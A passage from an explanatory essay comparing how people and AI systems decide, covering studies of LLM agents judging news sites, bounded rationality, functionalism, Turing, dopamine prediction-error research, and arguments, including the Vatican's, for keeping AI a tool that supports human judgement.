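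The comparison with people was much smaller. The researchers built a chain of agents on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and recruited 50 Italian volunteers with no training in assessing sources. Both groups chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave a verdict. Each volunteer judged six sites, and together they covered 37, but some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison used only 27.

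The agents rejected as unreliable 77% of the sites that the volunteers found reliable. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first among their criteria. The agents also tended to put transparency about ownership in their top three, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

Loru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from contextual reasoning to pattern matching. Their data fit at least as well with a difference in expertise: the volunteers may have judged as novices, and the agents as systems trained on what experts have written. The agents caught every unreliable site, although they also rejected many good ones, while the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The researchers also note that checking who owns a site is what professional fact-checkers do. Separating human judgement from machine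 judgement would require putting NewsGuard's own raters through the same procedure.

The two groups' agreement about accuracy is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to deliberation in the volunteers and to word associations in the agents, but the rankings don't show this. Loru and colleagues cautiously write in their abstract that such associations "could influence" the models' evaluations. The Scientific American article drops this caution and claims that LLMs often match people for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

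*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) approaches the process from another side, by looking at how people change their minds. The researchers had LLMs stand in for particular participants. Every model failed to reproduce the views that people started with, and without the real starting views, the simulated changes of mind differed significantly from the real ones. But a person asked to guess a stranger's opinions would probably do badly as well. (Centaur, which its makers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, is a more serious attempt at predicting people.)

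### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from data about the past, while people form theories about what could be the case and then try to produce data that would support them, even when the existing data are against them. Felin and Holweg call the gap between what somebody believes and what the existing data support a "data-belief asymmetry". They argue that new knowledge depends on such gaps, which psychologists tend to count as bias.

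Their extended example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900, attempts at powered flight had a long record of failure, and some eminent scientists thought it hopeless. A system that forecast from that record would have given the next attempt poor odds. The Wright brothers believed it could be done and had ideas about how, so they knew what to measure. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings. They flew under power in December 1903.

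The example shows that predicting an outcome differs from choosing what to try, but it is less clear that a machine can only predict. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of success at 2%, and success would be worth 100 times the cost of trying. The expected return is then twice the cost. A system that made this calculation would build the wind tunnel even while predicting that flight was unlikely.

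Believing something before the data support it also has a poor record overall. The inventors of perpetual-motion machines did this, and we remember the Wrights because they turned out to be right. Felin and Holweg would presumably answer that the Wrights had a sound causal theory and the perpetual-motion inventors did not. That seems correct, but it makes the claim about beliefs depend on the claim about causal reasoning, so the question is whether machines can reason causally.

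### Short lives and single brains

Felin and Holweg also compare how people and LLMs learn language. By their estimate, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. An LLM of early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read that much.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that such differences exist because human thought is shaped by limits on time, computation and communication, and machines need not share any of these limits.

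Limited time forces people to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of encounters with tigers to recognise one would be killed before learning to do so. By contrast, AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play.

Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts. Computer scientists have worked out the shortest solution to every position of the Rubik's cube, and none takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions are stored in a huge lookup table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using intermediate goals such as completing one side, and their method fits in a short booklet. Go experts have found some AI moves alien for a related reason. The program makes a move because it slightly improves its prospects many steps later, so there may be no subgoal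 for a human to recognise.

People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they communicate by teaching, writing things down and setting up institutions such as scientific journals. Griffiths remarks that if a tiger ate an intelligent machine, the machine's data would survive, provided that it had already sent the data to another copy.

If Griffiths is right, the difference is real but depends on constraints, and machines that face the same constraints as we do should come to think more like us. He expects this of software that has to learn a new user's preferences quickly, for example. LLM agents are already constrained by how much text they can take in at once and by the cost of computing. The agents in the news-site experiment divided up the work and passed along written assessments, much as a committee would, though the researchers had designed the division. Griffiths also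 suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of "pre-training" that each of us gets before birth. A child therefore does not start from nothing, which makes the comparison between 36.5 million words and 13 trillion less fair than it looks.

Different constraints might also help explain why AI's abilities are so uneven, a pattern people in the field call "jagged intelligence". In humans, one skill often predicts similar skills, according to The Yale Review. AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they sometimes fail at primary-school problems. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple word problems, and every model they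 tested did substantially worse.

This is better evidence about process than an isolated wrong answer, because it concerns which abilities occur together. A person who can do olympiad mathematics has nearly always learned to solve problems like the kiwi one first. A system that can do olympiad mathematics but is unreliable on the easier problems probably acquired its skill in a different way. Newer models may well get Oliver's kiwis right, if only because the example is now famous, so a fair test needs unpublished variations. Until someone runs such a test on referrals, a model's excellent marks in medical exams are a poor guide to how it will handle referrals.

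### Systems that see, act and check

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible answers but think it rests on the wrong comparison. The seven fault lines compare a person who has a body, colleagues and institutions with a network that lacks its search tools, its users and the organisation that runs it. Yet much of a doctor's reliability comes from lab tests, written records and colleagues who can tell her she is wrong. Cabitza and Colombo also argue that people often reason from correlations alone, misjudge their own certainty and fail to suspend judgement when they should. This leaves open which of the seven differences would remain if a doctor were compared with a complete AI system of 2026.

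Parsing looks like the weakest of them. Tokenisation is only the first step in processing a text, and later layers of the network interpret each token using the tokens around it. Comparing tokenisation with a person's eventual understanding of a situation is like comparing light on the retina with recognising a friend. Cabitza and Colombo similarly object to comparing the movement of a pen with interpreting the legal argument that someone writes with it.

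The same applies to Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of text generation as a random walk from word to word, in which a "conclusion" is merely where the path stops. The probabilities at each step depend on the whole text so far, as their own notation allows. One could describe a doctor dictating a letter in the same way, with a probability for each word given all the previous ones. The dispute is about what produces those probabilities, and the description leaves that open.

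Grounding varies between systems. Many models now accept images and sound, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that this access is still second-hand, because the model doesn't explore anything with a body. That objection is fair for a model given a photograph, but less so for an agent that can order a blood test and read the result, or change a program and run it to see whether it still crashes. In practice, though, a medical agent still depends on somebody to record how the patient looks.

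Tests of social understanding give mixed evidence on the experience fault. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people at understanding irony, about as well at recognising that somebody else holds a false belief, and worse at noticing faux pas. In another comparison, six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence on which people had originally averaged 56%. However, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* reports Suzgun's finding that LLMs systematically fail to separate belief from knowledge and fact, particularly in the first person. LLMs can evidently pass many of these tests without a human upbringing, but their grasp of other minds has odd gaps.

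Reinforcement learning changes what the model learns to do. In one common form, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. An unusual but correct line of working then becomes more likely than a plausible wrong one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that an LLM distinguishes only likely continuations from unlikely ones, never true from false. For problems with checkable answers, this training makes the true answer more likely. It helps less with a referral, because months may pass before anyone learns whether the patient had cancer, and there is no answer key for her wishes.

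A reward also doesn't make the system care about the patient. The motivation and value faults therefore still apply, but they concern what a judgement means to whoever makes it and who is responsible for it. Like Jaeger's similar point about having something at stake, they don't show that the judgement will be worse.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider systems with tools and access to documents, and think such additions make an LLM "more convincing rather than more knowing". This is hard to accept for the referral agent, which writes 6% because the risk calculator returned 6%, and would normally have written 1% if the calculator had returned 1%. The system as a whole has access to this patient's risk, even though the network alone does not. Cabitza and Colombo point out that astronomers learn from a telescope even though it doesn't perceive anything either. An agent can enter the wrong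 symptoms or ignore the result, which is a reason to test the whole system.

Causal reasoning is harder to assess. The models did worse on unfamiliar causal questions, which shows that they relied on familiar associations, but only a fall to the level of guessing would show that they had nothing else. Those studies also predate 2026, though scepticism has continued. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, although one of the works it cites for this is Felin and Holweg's. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* denies that LLMs have causal models of disease in the human sense. *The sophist in the server* takes a middle view. It grants that LLMs reason in a limited sense, because they now criticise their own work, look things up and verify some of what they find, but it holds that their reasoning still works mainly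 through plausible language and has little connection to biological mechanisms.

An agent that can act can learn about causes in a way that a text predictor cannot. If a program crashes, the agent can change one line, leave the rest alone and run it again. Felin and Holweg credit people with this ability to intervene in the world, but AI agents now have it too. That doesn't show that they choose their interventions well. The example of the iron tablets suggests a simple test of causal understanding in medicine. A tester could give the agent two patient records that differ only in whether the man took the tablets, and check whether it treats the recovered blood count as equally reassuring in both.

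On metacognition, the claim that an LLM can't withhold judgement is wrong as it stands, because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other. What matters is whether the model produces it in the right cases, and that depends partly on how people score its answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains $p - c(1-p)$ on average by answering, which is positive only if

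$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nothing, it should always guess. Most benchmarks measure only the share of correct answers, as The Yale Review notes, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that guesses. Some of the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute to the architecture may therefore come from this incentive.

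Better scoring would help only if something in the model tracks $p$, and The Yale Review reports that today's systems still lack a sense of when to be confident. Where a quick check exists, the agent can partly make up for this, since running the code will reveal an error it had not detected. A referral has no such check, so a hospital would have to compare the agent's stated confidence with the outcomes of many patients. Doctors' confidence would be worth testing in the same way, given how often the Spanish GPs' sense of alarm proved false.

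### Whether the reasons given afterwards are the real ones

Much of the case for a different process relies on how models justify their judgements. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi reports that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people considered facts, earlier events and experience. This is evidence about the process only if the justifications describe it accurately. An LLM generates its justification in the same way as its verdict, so the justification may be plausible without describing how the LLM reached that verdict.

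People may not explain their judgements much better. Cabitza and Colombo note that people rationalise commitments they formed for other reasons. They draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1868 that we know what goes on inside us only by inference from external facts, and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater, who thinks the mind improvises its interpretations and has no hidden store of beliefs and motives to consult. These views are contested, but there are reasons to doubt the explanations in the news-site experiment without accepting them. The volunteers ranked accuracy first, but their verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. They had also ranked the criteria before seeing any of the sites, so the ranking records what they thought should matter. The agents' ranking is no better as evidence, because one agent ranked the criteria and another gave the verdict.

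Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is somewhat more informative than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the answer depends on the text before it. But that reasoning can still leave out the factor that decided the answer.

A more reliable method is to change one thing and see whether the verdict changes. Loru and colleagues did this when they removed the homepage and left the web address. The Yale Review describes a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of the malignant ones more often had a ruler in them. The people training the network did not notice this at first. Covering the rulers would have revealed that the network relied on them. A hospital could test its referral agent in the same way, by changing a patient's postcode or adding an irrelevant detail to the record, and could give its doctors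 the same altered cases.

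## The view that deciding is a process any suitable machine can run

Even if today's LLMs judge differently from doctors, a machine of some other design might not. Functionalists think nothing about living matter rules this out, because they define a mental process by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it brings about. Different materials can fill the same role, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal do when they drive a clock. The drift-diffusion model already describes deciding by its role, since its equation has no term for neurons.

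Under functionalism, matching a person's behaviour is not enough to show that a machine decides as that person does. A machine that looked up every case in a giant table of a certain doctor's answers would refer the same patients as she does, but it would never weigh one symptom against another, so most functionalists would deny that it decides as she does. A functionalist can therefore agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues about present LLMs and still reject step 2 of the five-step case, the claim that any machine must decide differently.

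### Turing on continuous brains and digital machines

A digital computer moves between separate states, whereas the size of a nerve impulse can vary continuously. A small difference in the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to what the neuron sends on. Turing (1950) considered the objection that a digital machine could therefore never imitate a nervous system. His standard was the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart by their typed answers.

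He replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that isn't digital. If someone asked the analyser for the value of π, a digital computer couldn't predict exactly what it would print. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

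The same reasoning applies to a doctor who might refer a borderline patient on Monday and send a similar one home on Friday. A machine can imitate her without predicting each choice, as long as it refers such patients about as often as she does. But this reasoning concerns only behaviour. In Turing's example, the computer and the analyser give the same kind of answer for π by different processes, since only the computer draws its answer from a list.

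Turing also anticipated the argument about rules that Dreyfus later made against AI. He agreed that nobody can write down what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones may have no rule for when a fault turns both on. But Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a body. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Similarly, an LLM runs on fixed arithmetic but has no written rule for when weight loss matters.

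Such laws could exist even if we failed to find them by watching someone. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier outputs.

### People and computers as symbol systems

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a stronger claim, about process, in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They described people and computers as "physical symbol systems". Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, that it can combine into larger structures, and processes that create, change and destroy these structures. A structure stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. By this definition, a patient's number in the booking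 system stands for the patient, because the software can use it to give her an appointment.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that engineers could organise any large enough system of this kind to be intelligent. They meant the comparison with people literally. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote a 1958 reply in which Simon and Newell explained that they used terms for programs in exactly the same sense as for humans.

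Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited programs that played chess or interpreted visual scenes. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. They had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and many of the basic mechanisms in their program, the General Problem Solver, came from analysing what those people said. They also argued that no rival theory had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour on complex tasks.

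Neural networks have since become a rival to the physical symbol system hypothesis, or perhaps an unexpected confirmation of it. An LLM runs on a general-purpose computer, so at that level it is a symbol system. But it computes mostly with long lists of numbers to which nobody assigned meanings. The encyclopedia entry *Physical symbol system* notes that if these count as symbols too, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that intelligence can be digitised. If they don't count, LLMs are evidence against the hypothesis's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. A functionalist can accept either result, because functionalism requires that different materials can run the same process, but not that the process manipulates symbols.

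### Deciders with limited means

Simon's account of choice has held up better, partly because it assumes less about what happens inside the decider. In the early 1950s, economists commonly described a decider who knows the available options, can put a value on every outcome and picks the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, which he later called "bounded rationality".

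One of his examples is a man selling a house who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The seller can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. If one offer in five does, he will see five offers on average before he sells, and if he holds out for a price that only one in fifty would meet, he will see fifty on average. He never has to compare all possible buyers, and he can lower his price if the offers disappoint him.

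In Simon's chess example, eight moves by each player from a mid-game position can unfold in about $10^{24}$ legal ways. He tried looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, then checking the opponent's possible replies. In two positions, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

A program short of time can use the same methods. Przegalinska argues in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that Simon meant bounded rationality to cover both biological and artificial thinking. Simon's lecture with Newell supports this reading, since it attributes limited processing resources to real symbol systems "in computer or man". Bounded rationality also helps the functionalist's case. If, as Griffiths argued, many of the differences between people and machines come from such limits, they are differences of degree, because engineers can change a machine's limits.

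But the same problem can have different solutions. A GP with ten minutes for a consultation may rely on how the patient looks, while an agent that can read twenty years of records in seconds may rely on a slow trend in the patient's blood count. Both are coping with limits, and each could miss something the other noticed.

Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, go further and argue that human and artificial cognition work by comparable mechanisms. They compare the two across 363 articles and conclude that both depend on statistical processing, association and approximation, and that both are prone to bias and distorted memory. They accept that people and machines differ in embodiment, intentions and experience. Their review is a useful reply to critics who measure machines against a perfectly logical human. It is weaker evidence of a shared process, because they aimed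 to support the case that the two are alike, and because "approximation" is a broad term that also describes weather forecasting.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The gradual replacement argument is meant to show that the material doesn't matter. Surgeons replace one neuron in the GP's brain with an artificial part that sends the same signals to the same neighbouring neurons whenever the original would have fired. The neighbours therefore do what they would have done anyway, and so does everything that depends on them, including the muscles she uses to sign a referral. The surgeons then replace the rest of her neurons one by one. No replacement changes what she does, so after roughly 86 billion of them, a doctor with no neurons left refers the same patients she would have referred before.

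Arguments from gradual change often go wrong. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but eventually the heap is gone. The argument about behaviour avoids this mistake because each replacement leaves the signals exactly as they were, so any number of replacements does too. Real parts wouldn't be exact, but neurons are also noisy, so the parts would only need to vary in the way that neurons do, as with Turing's π.

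To have the "same input and output" as a neuron, a replacement part would have to respond to hormones as well as electrical pulses, and strengthen or weaken its connections with experience. If the parts copied only the pulses, the doctor might complete a consultation but be unable to remember it. The argument assumes that engineers could build a part that does all of this, and nobody has shown that they could.

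Jaeger could add that neurons also repair themselves. A replacement part that repaired itself might be close to a living cell, in which case the surgeons would have replaced living parts with other living parts. If the parts didn't maintain themselves, the doctor would need regular servicing, but she would make the same decisions between services. So if such parts are possible, deciding as well as she does doesn't depend on self-maintenance.

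We learn more about process from this than from Turing's example, because the doctor keeps the organisation of her brain as well as her behaviour. But it doesn't show that a digital program could do the same, since the artificial parts might not be digital. A functionalist would have to argue separately that a computer could calculate what all the parts do, which is the idea behind brain emulation. We also can't conclude anything about LLMs from this argument, because nobody made an LLM by copying a brain part by part.

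The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the doctor would still be conscious. Otherwise her experience would have to fade or vanish while she went on insisting that nothing had changed, which he found hard to believe. Someone who agrees with Searle can answer that this is what would happen. Asking her wouldn't settle the question, because the set-up guarantees that she will say the same things in either case.

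### A learning rule found in machines and brains

The most impressive evidence for a shared process comes from research on learning. Turing suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. He pointed out that this method doesn't require the machine to have feelings.

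The difficulty is that rewards often come late. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach the dead end many steps later, and it somehow has to learn which turn to avoid. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, solves this by learning from changes in expectation. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward still to come from its current situation $s$. When it moves to the next situation $s'$, it calculates an error:

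$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are the learner's updated estimate, and the last is its previous estimate. If $\delta$ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the learner raises $V(s)$ by a fraction of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is negative, it lowers $V(s)$ in the same way. The rat can learn before it reaches the food, because arriving at a promising junction already produces a positive $\delta$.

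Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the learner corrects its estimate by half of each error. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the estimate just before it stays at 0. On the first trial the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the juice produces an error of 1, which raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the error at the juice falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

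| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | δ when the light appears | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many, but no juice | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, and it becomes negative if the juice fails to arrive. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys behave in the same way. The monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Before training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell below normal at the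 moment the juice was due, even though this was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time.

The rule also explains blocking, an odd effect in animal learning. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. The rat learns nothing about the sound, although it now comes before food every time. The light already predicts the food, so $\delta$ is zero and no further learning occurs.

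Data on how animals learn inspired temporal-difference learning, so it is not very surprising that the method reproduces animal behaviour. But those data concerned what animals do, and finding the error it computes in the firing of particular cells is a further result. This gives evidence about process that matching choices can't provide.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes studies in which researchers made the dopamine neurons of mice sensitive to light and then used light to switch them on. The mice learned to press a lever to get the stimulation, and some kept pressing even when it came with a shock to the feet.

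### From one prediction to many

In the 1997 account, dopamine neurons all respond in much the same way and together signal a single number. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that the brain instead learns the whole range of possible rewards. The idea came from AI programs that learn a distribution of rewards and not only the average.

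A set of slightly different learners can do this. Suppose a cue is followed by either no juice or 10 drops, with equal probability. A learner that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 5. If it gives good surprises three times the weight, its prediction $V$ settles where $3(10 - V) = V$, which is 7.5. If it gives bad surprises three times the weight, it settles at 2.5. A guaranteed 5 drops would have the same average as this gamble but would bring all three predictions to 5, so the three predictions together distinguish the two cases.

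If the proposal is right, then after training on the gamble, a reward of 6 drops should increase the firing of a neuron whose prediction is 5 and reduce the firing of one whose prediction is 7.5. Dabney and colleagues recorded from single neurons in mice and reported strong evidence for their proposal. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response changed from a dip to a burst. Those that gave more weight to good surprises tended to need a larger reward to burst, and the researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. According to *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a code for the average alone would not produce these systematic differences.

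*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* applied a similar measure to the front of the brain. Many neurons there fire more after any cue, even one that predicts a poor reward, so the researchers had to define the switching point differently. Similar results in the two regions therefore don't necessarily mean that the neurons do the same job.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with a single error signal sent to the whole brain. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports signals resembling temporal-difference errors throughout the striatum, an area involved in choosing actions, but whether they are biased towards positive or negative errors depends on the region. In *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning*, mice had to adjust when the rewarded side changed. Early on, dopamine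 activity on one side of the brain distinguished reward from no reward after the mouse turned to the opposite side, but not after it turned to the same side.

These results complicate the theory but do not refute its central idea. The neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues go further, proposing that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to find its cause, rather than signalling an error in a forward prediction. If they are right, the neurons follow a different rule from the one in the equation, and functionalists can no longer use this example. That would not refute the general functionalist argument, because a program could follow the rule they propose too.

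### What a shared rule leaves open

Two systems can share a learning rule without sharing an architecture. Schultz and colleagues described a simulated creature with only three colour detectors and one prediction unit, which used the temporal-difference rule to learn which coloured blocks contained the most reward. If the prediction-error account is right, the creature and the GP share this rule, but they have almost nothing else in common.

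The rule also concerns learning, whereas a referral mostly uses what the decider has already learned. An LLM agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it computes no temporal-difference error when it books the appointment. In training, some reinforcement-learning methods for LLMs use these errors, while others compare the scores of several complete attempts. A single error signal is also too crude to explain much human choice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided only by such a signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

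Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributed to an error, and neuroscientists dispute whether brains do anything similar. In a chain of two connections with strengths 0.5 and 2, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the output should have been higher, strengthening the first connection will help. But if the second connection had a strength of −2, strengthening the first would lower the output further. The right change to the first connection therefore depends on the strength of the second. Software can look up that strength, but a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, has no known way of reading the strength of synapses further along.

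Defenders of a brain-like version reply that the error signal may not need exact information. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust to them. Early versions of this method did badly on difficult image-recognition tasks, but later variants have done better. A brain could therefore use something like backpropagation, though this work isn't evidence that brains do.

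A functionalist can say that none of this matters, because how a decider learned is separate from how it decides. Two doctors may weigh the symptoms of bowel cancer in the same way, even if one learned to spot it from lectures and the other from twenty years of patients. This answer is good but incomplete, because two learning methods may also produce different ways of weighing symptoms, and we could find out only by examining the finished systems.

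Functionalism also leaves open how detailed a description of the role has to be. If deciding is just taking in information and selecting a response, a thermostat decides. If the role includes every interaction among a doctor's neurons, perhaps only a near-copy of her brain would qualify, which would rule out other doctors. The useful description lies somewhere in between, and people who disagree about whether an LLM "really" decides are often choosing different levels of detail. For the referral, a sensible level would include how the decider responds to new evidence, how it weighs a missed cancer against a needless test, and when it stops to ask for more information. A machine could match a doctor on all of these without learning as she did.

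The last objection is that a perfect simulation of deciding might still not be deciding. The functionalist's comparison with a calculator works because addition produces information. Choosing whether to refer a patient seems to produce information too, and the appointment that follows is real. Someone who thinks a decision must include a feeling, such as the doctor's unease about sending a patient home, will not accept this.

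Turing compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. Each time we explain one of the mind's functions mechanically, we conclude that it wasn't the real mind and strip it away. We may eventually find that the last skin has nothing in it. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument. The analogy describes what we should find if functionalism is true, but an opponent can expect to find feeling at the centre.

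## The case for AI as a tool that supports human judgement

Not every argument for keeping AI a tool depends on whether a simulated decision is a real one. Some people argue that machines are good at different things from people, or are a different sort of thing altogether, and so should help people decide without replacing them. Others argue that a capable system that pursues goals by itself would be dangerous even if it reasoned exactly as a person does.

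### Licklider's partnership

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He found that he spent about 85% of what he had regarded as thinking time getting ready to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

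*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) suggested that machines could do most of the work that takes up a thinker's day, though Licklider admitted that his sample of one subject was inadequate. He described people as noisy and slow but flexible, and computers as fast and accurate but bound by their programs. In his partnership, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and test the hypotheses against data. For example, a GP might suspect that a patient began losing weight before being widowed, and the computer would plot ten years of weights so that the GP could check at a glance.

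People would also deal with unlikely situations that programmers hadn't planned for. Licklider pointed out that, taken together, these are often too common to neglect. For example, if a program can't handle 200 kinds of case, and each kind turns up independently once in 10,000 consultations, the program will fail in about 2% of consultations.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems in which human operators mainly do the tasks that engineers have failed to automate. A doctor who spends her afternoon clicking "approve" on an AI agent's referrals is more like one of those operators than a partner in Licklider's sense, although she formally makes the final decision.

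Licklider didn't think the differences would last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human. He cited an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He qualified even his rule that people set the goals with "at least in the early years". His argument therefore depends only on a difference of degree, so it weakens as that difference shrinks. LLM agents already propose hypotheses and choose which records to look at. Licklider had assigned the first job to people and given computers a secondary role in the second.

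### The Vatican's argument from the whole person

The Catholic Church bases a similar recommendation on a difference it considers permanent. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, makes the most explicit argument that AI should remain a tool because of this difference.

The Vatican argues that humans and AI are called intelligent in different senses. In its view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and is closely connected with loving, choosing and desiring. It grows through experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation. People call an AI system intelligent because it produces suitable responses, regardless of how it does so. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that people should use it "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". In medicine, it wants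 a human being always to make the decisions about treatment. An AI agent could then gather the patient's records and draft the referral letter, but a doctor would have to decide whether to send it.

A footnote extends the argument to any future artificial general intelligence, which would remain functional however intelligent it seemed. This provides step 2 of the five-step case, the claim that machines must decide differently from living beings whatever their design. The claim is stronger than Jaeger's, because he allows that someone might one day make an artificial organism. Elsewhere the wording is more cautious, as when the Vatican says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

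The permanent version rests on the theological belief that the intellect's power to transcend the material world and the freedom of the will belong to the soul. Anyone who doesn't share this belief needs another reason to think a functional intelligence must lack something, because functionalists regard human intelligence as functional too. The Vatican also warns that a functionalist outlook leads people to value one another by the work they can do, which would endanger those who are unconscious or very ill. But that outlook is different from functionalism about the mind. A philosopher can define pain by its role in the mind and still believe an unconscious patient matters as much as anyone else.

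Even if the Vatican is right about the difference, it doesn't follow that AI should only complement people. A pocket calculator doesn't understand numbers as a mathematician does, yet people don't redo its sums by hand. The Vatican reaches its recommendation by adding the premise that only persons can be morally responsible. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, whereas human beings can also decide in their hearts. It adds that people who follow a machine's results are responsible for the power they have delegated. This suggests that some delegation is acceptable, as long as somebody is accountable for it.

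Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than a departmental note. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The letter repeats the contrast between human and artificial intelligence but denies that technology is merely a tool.

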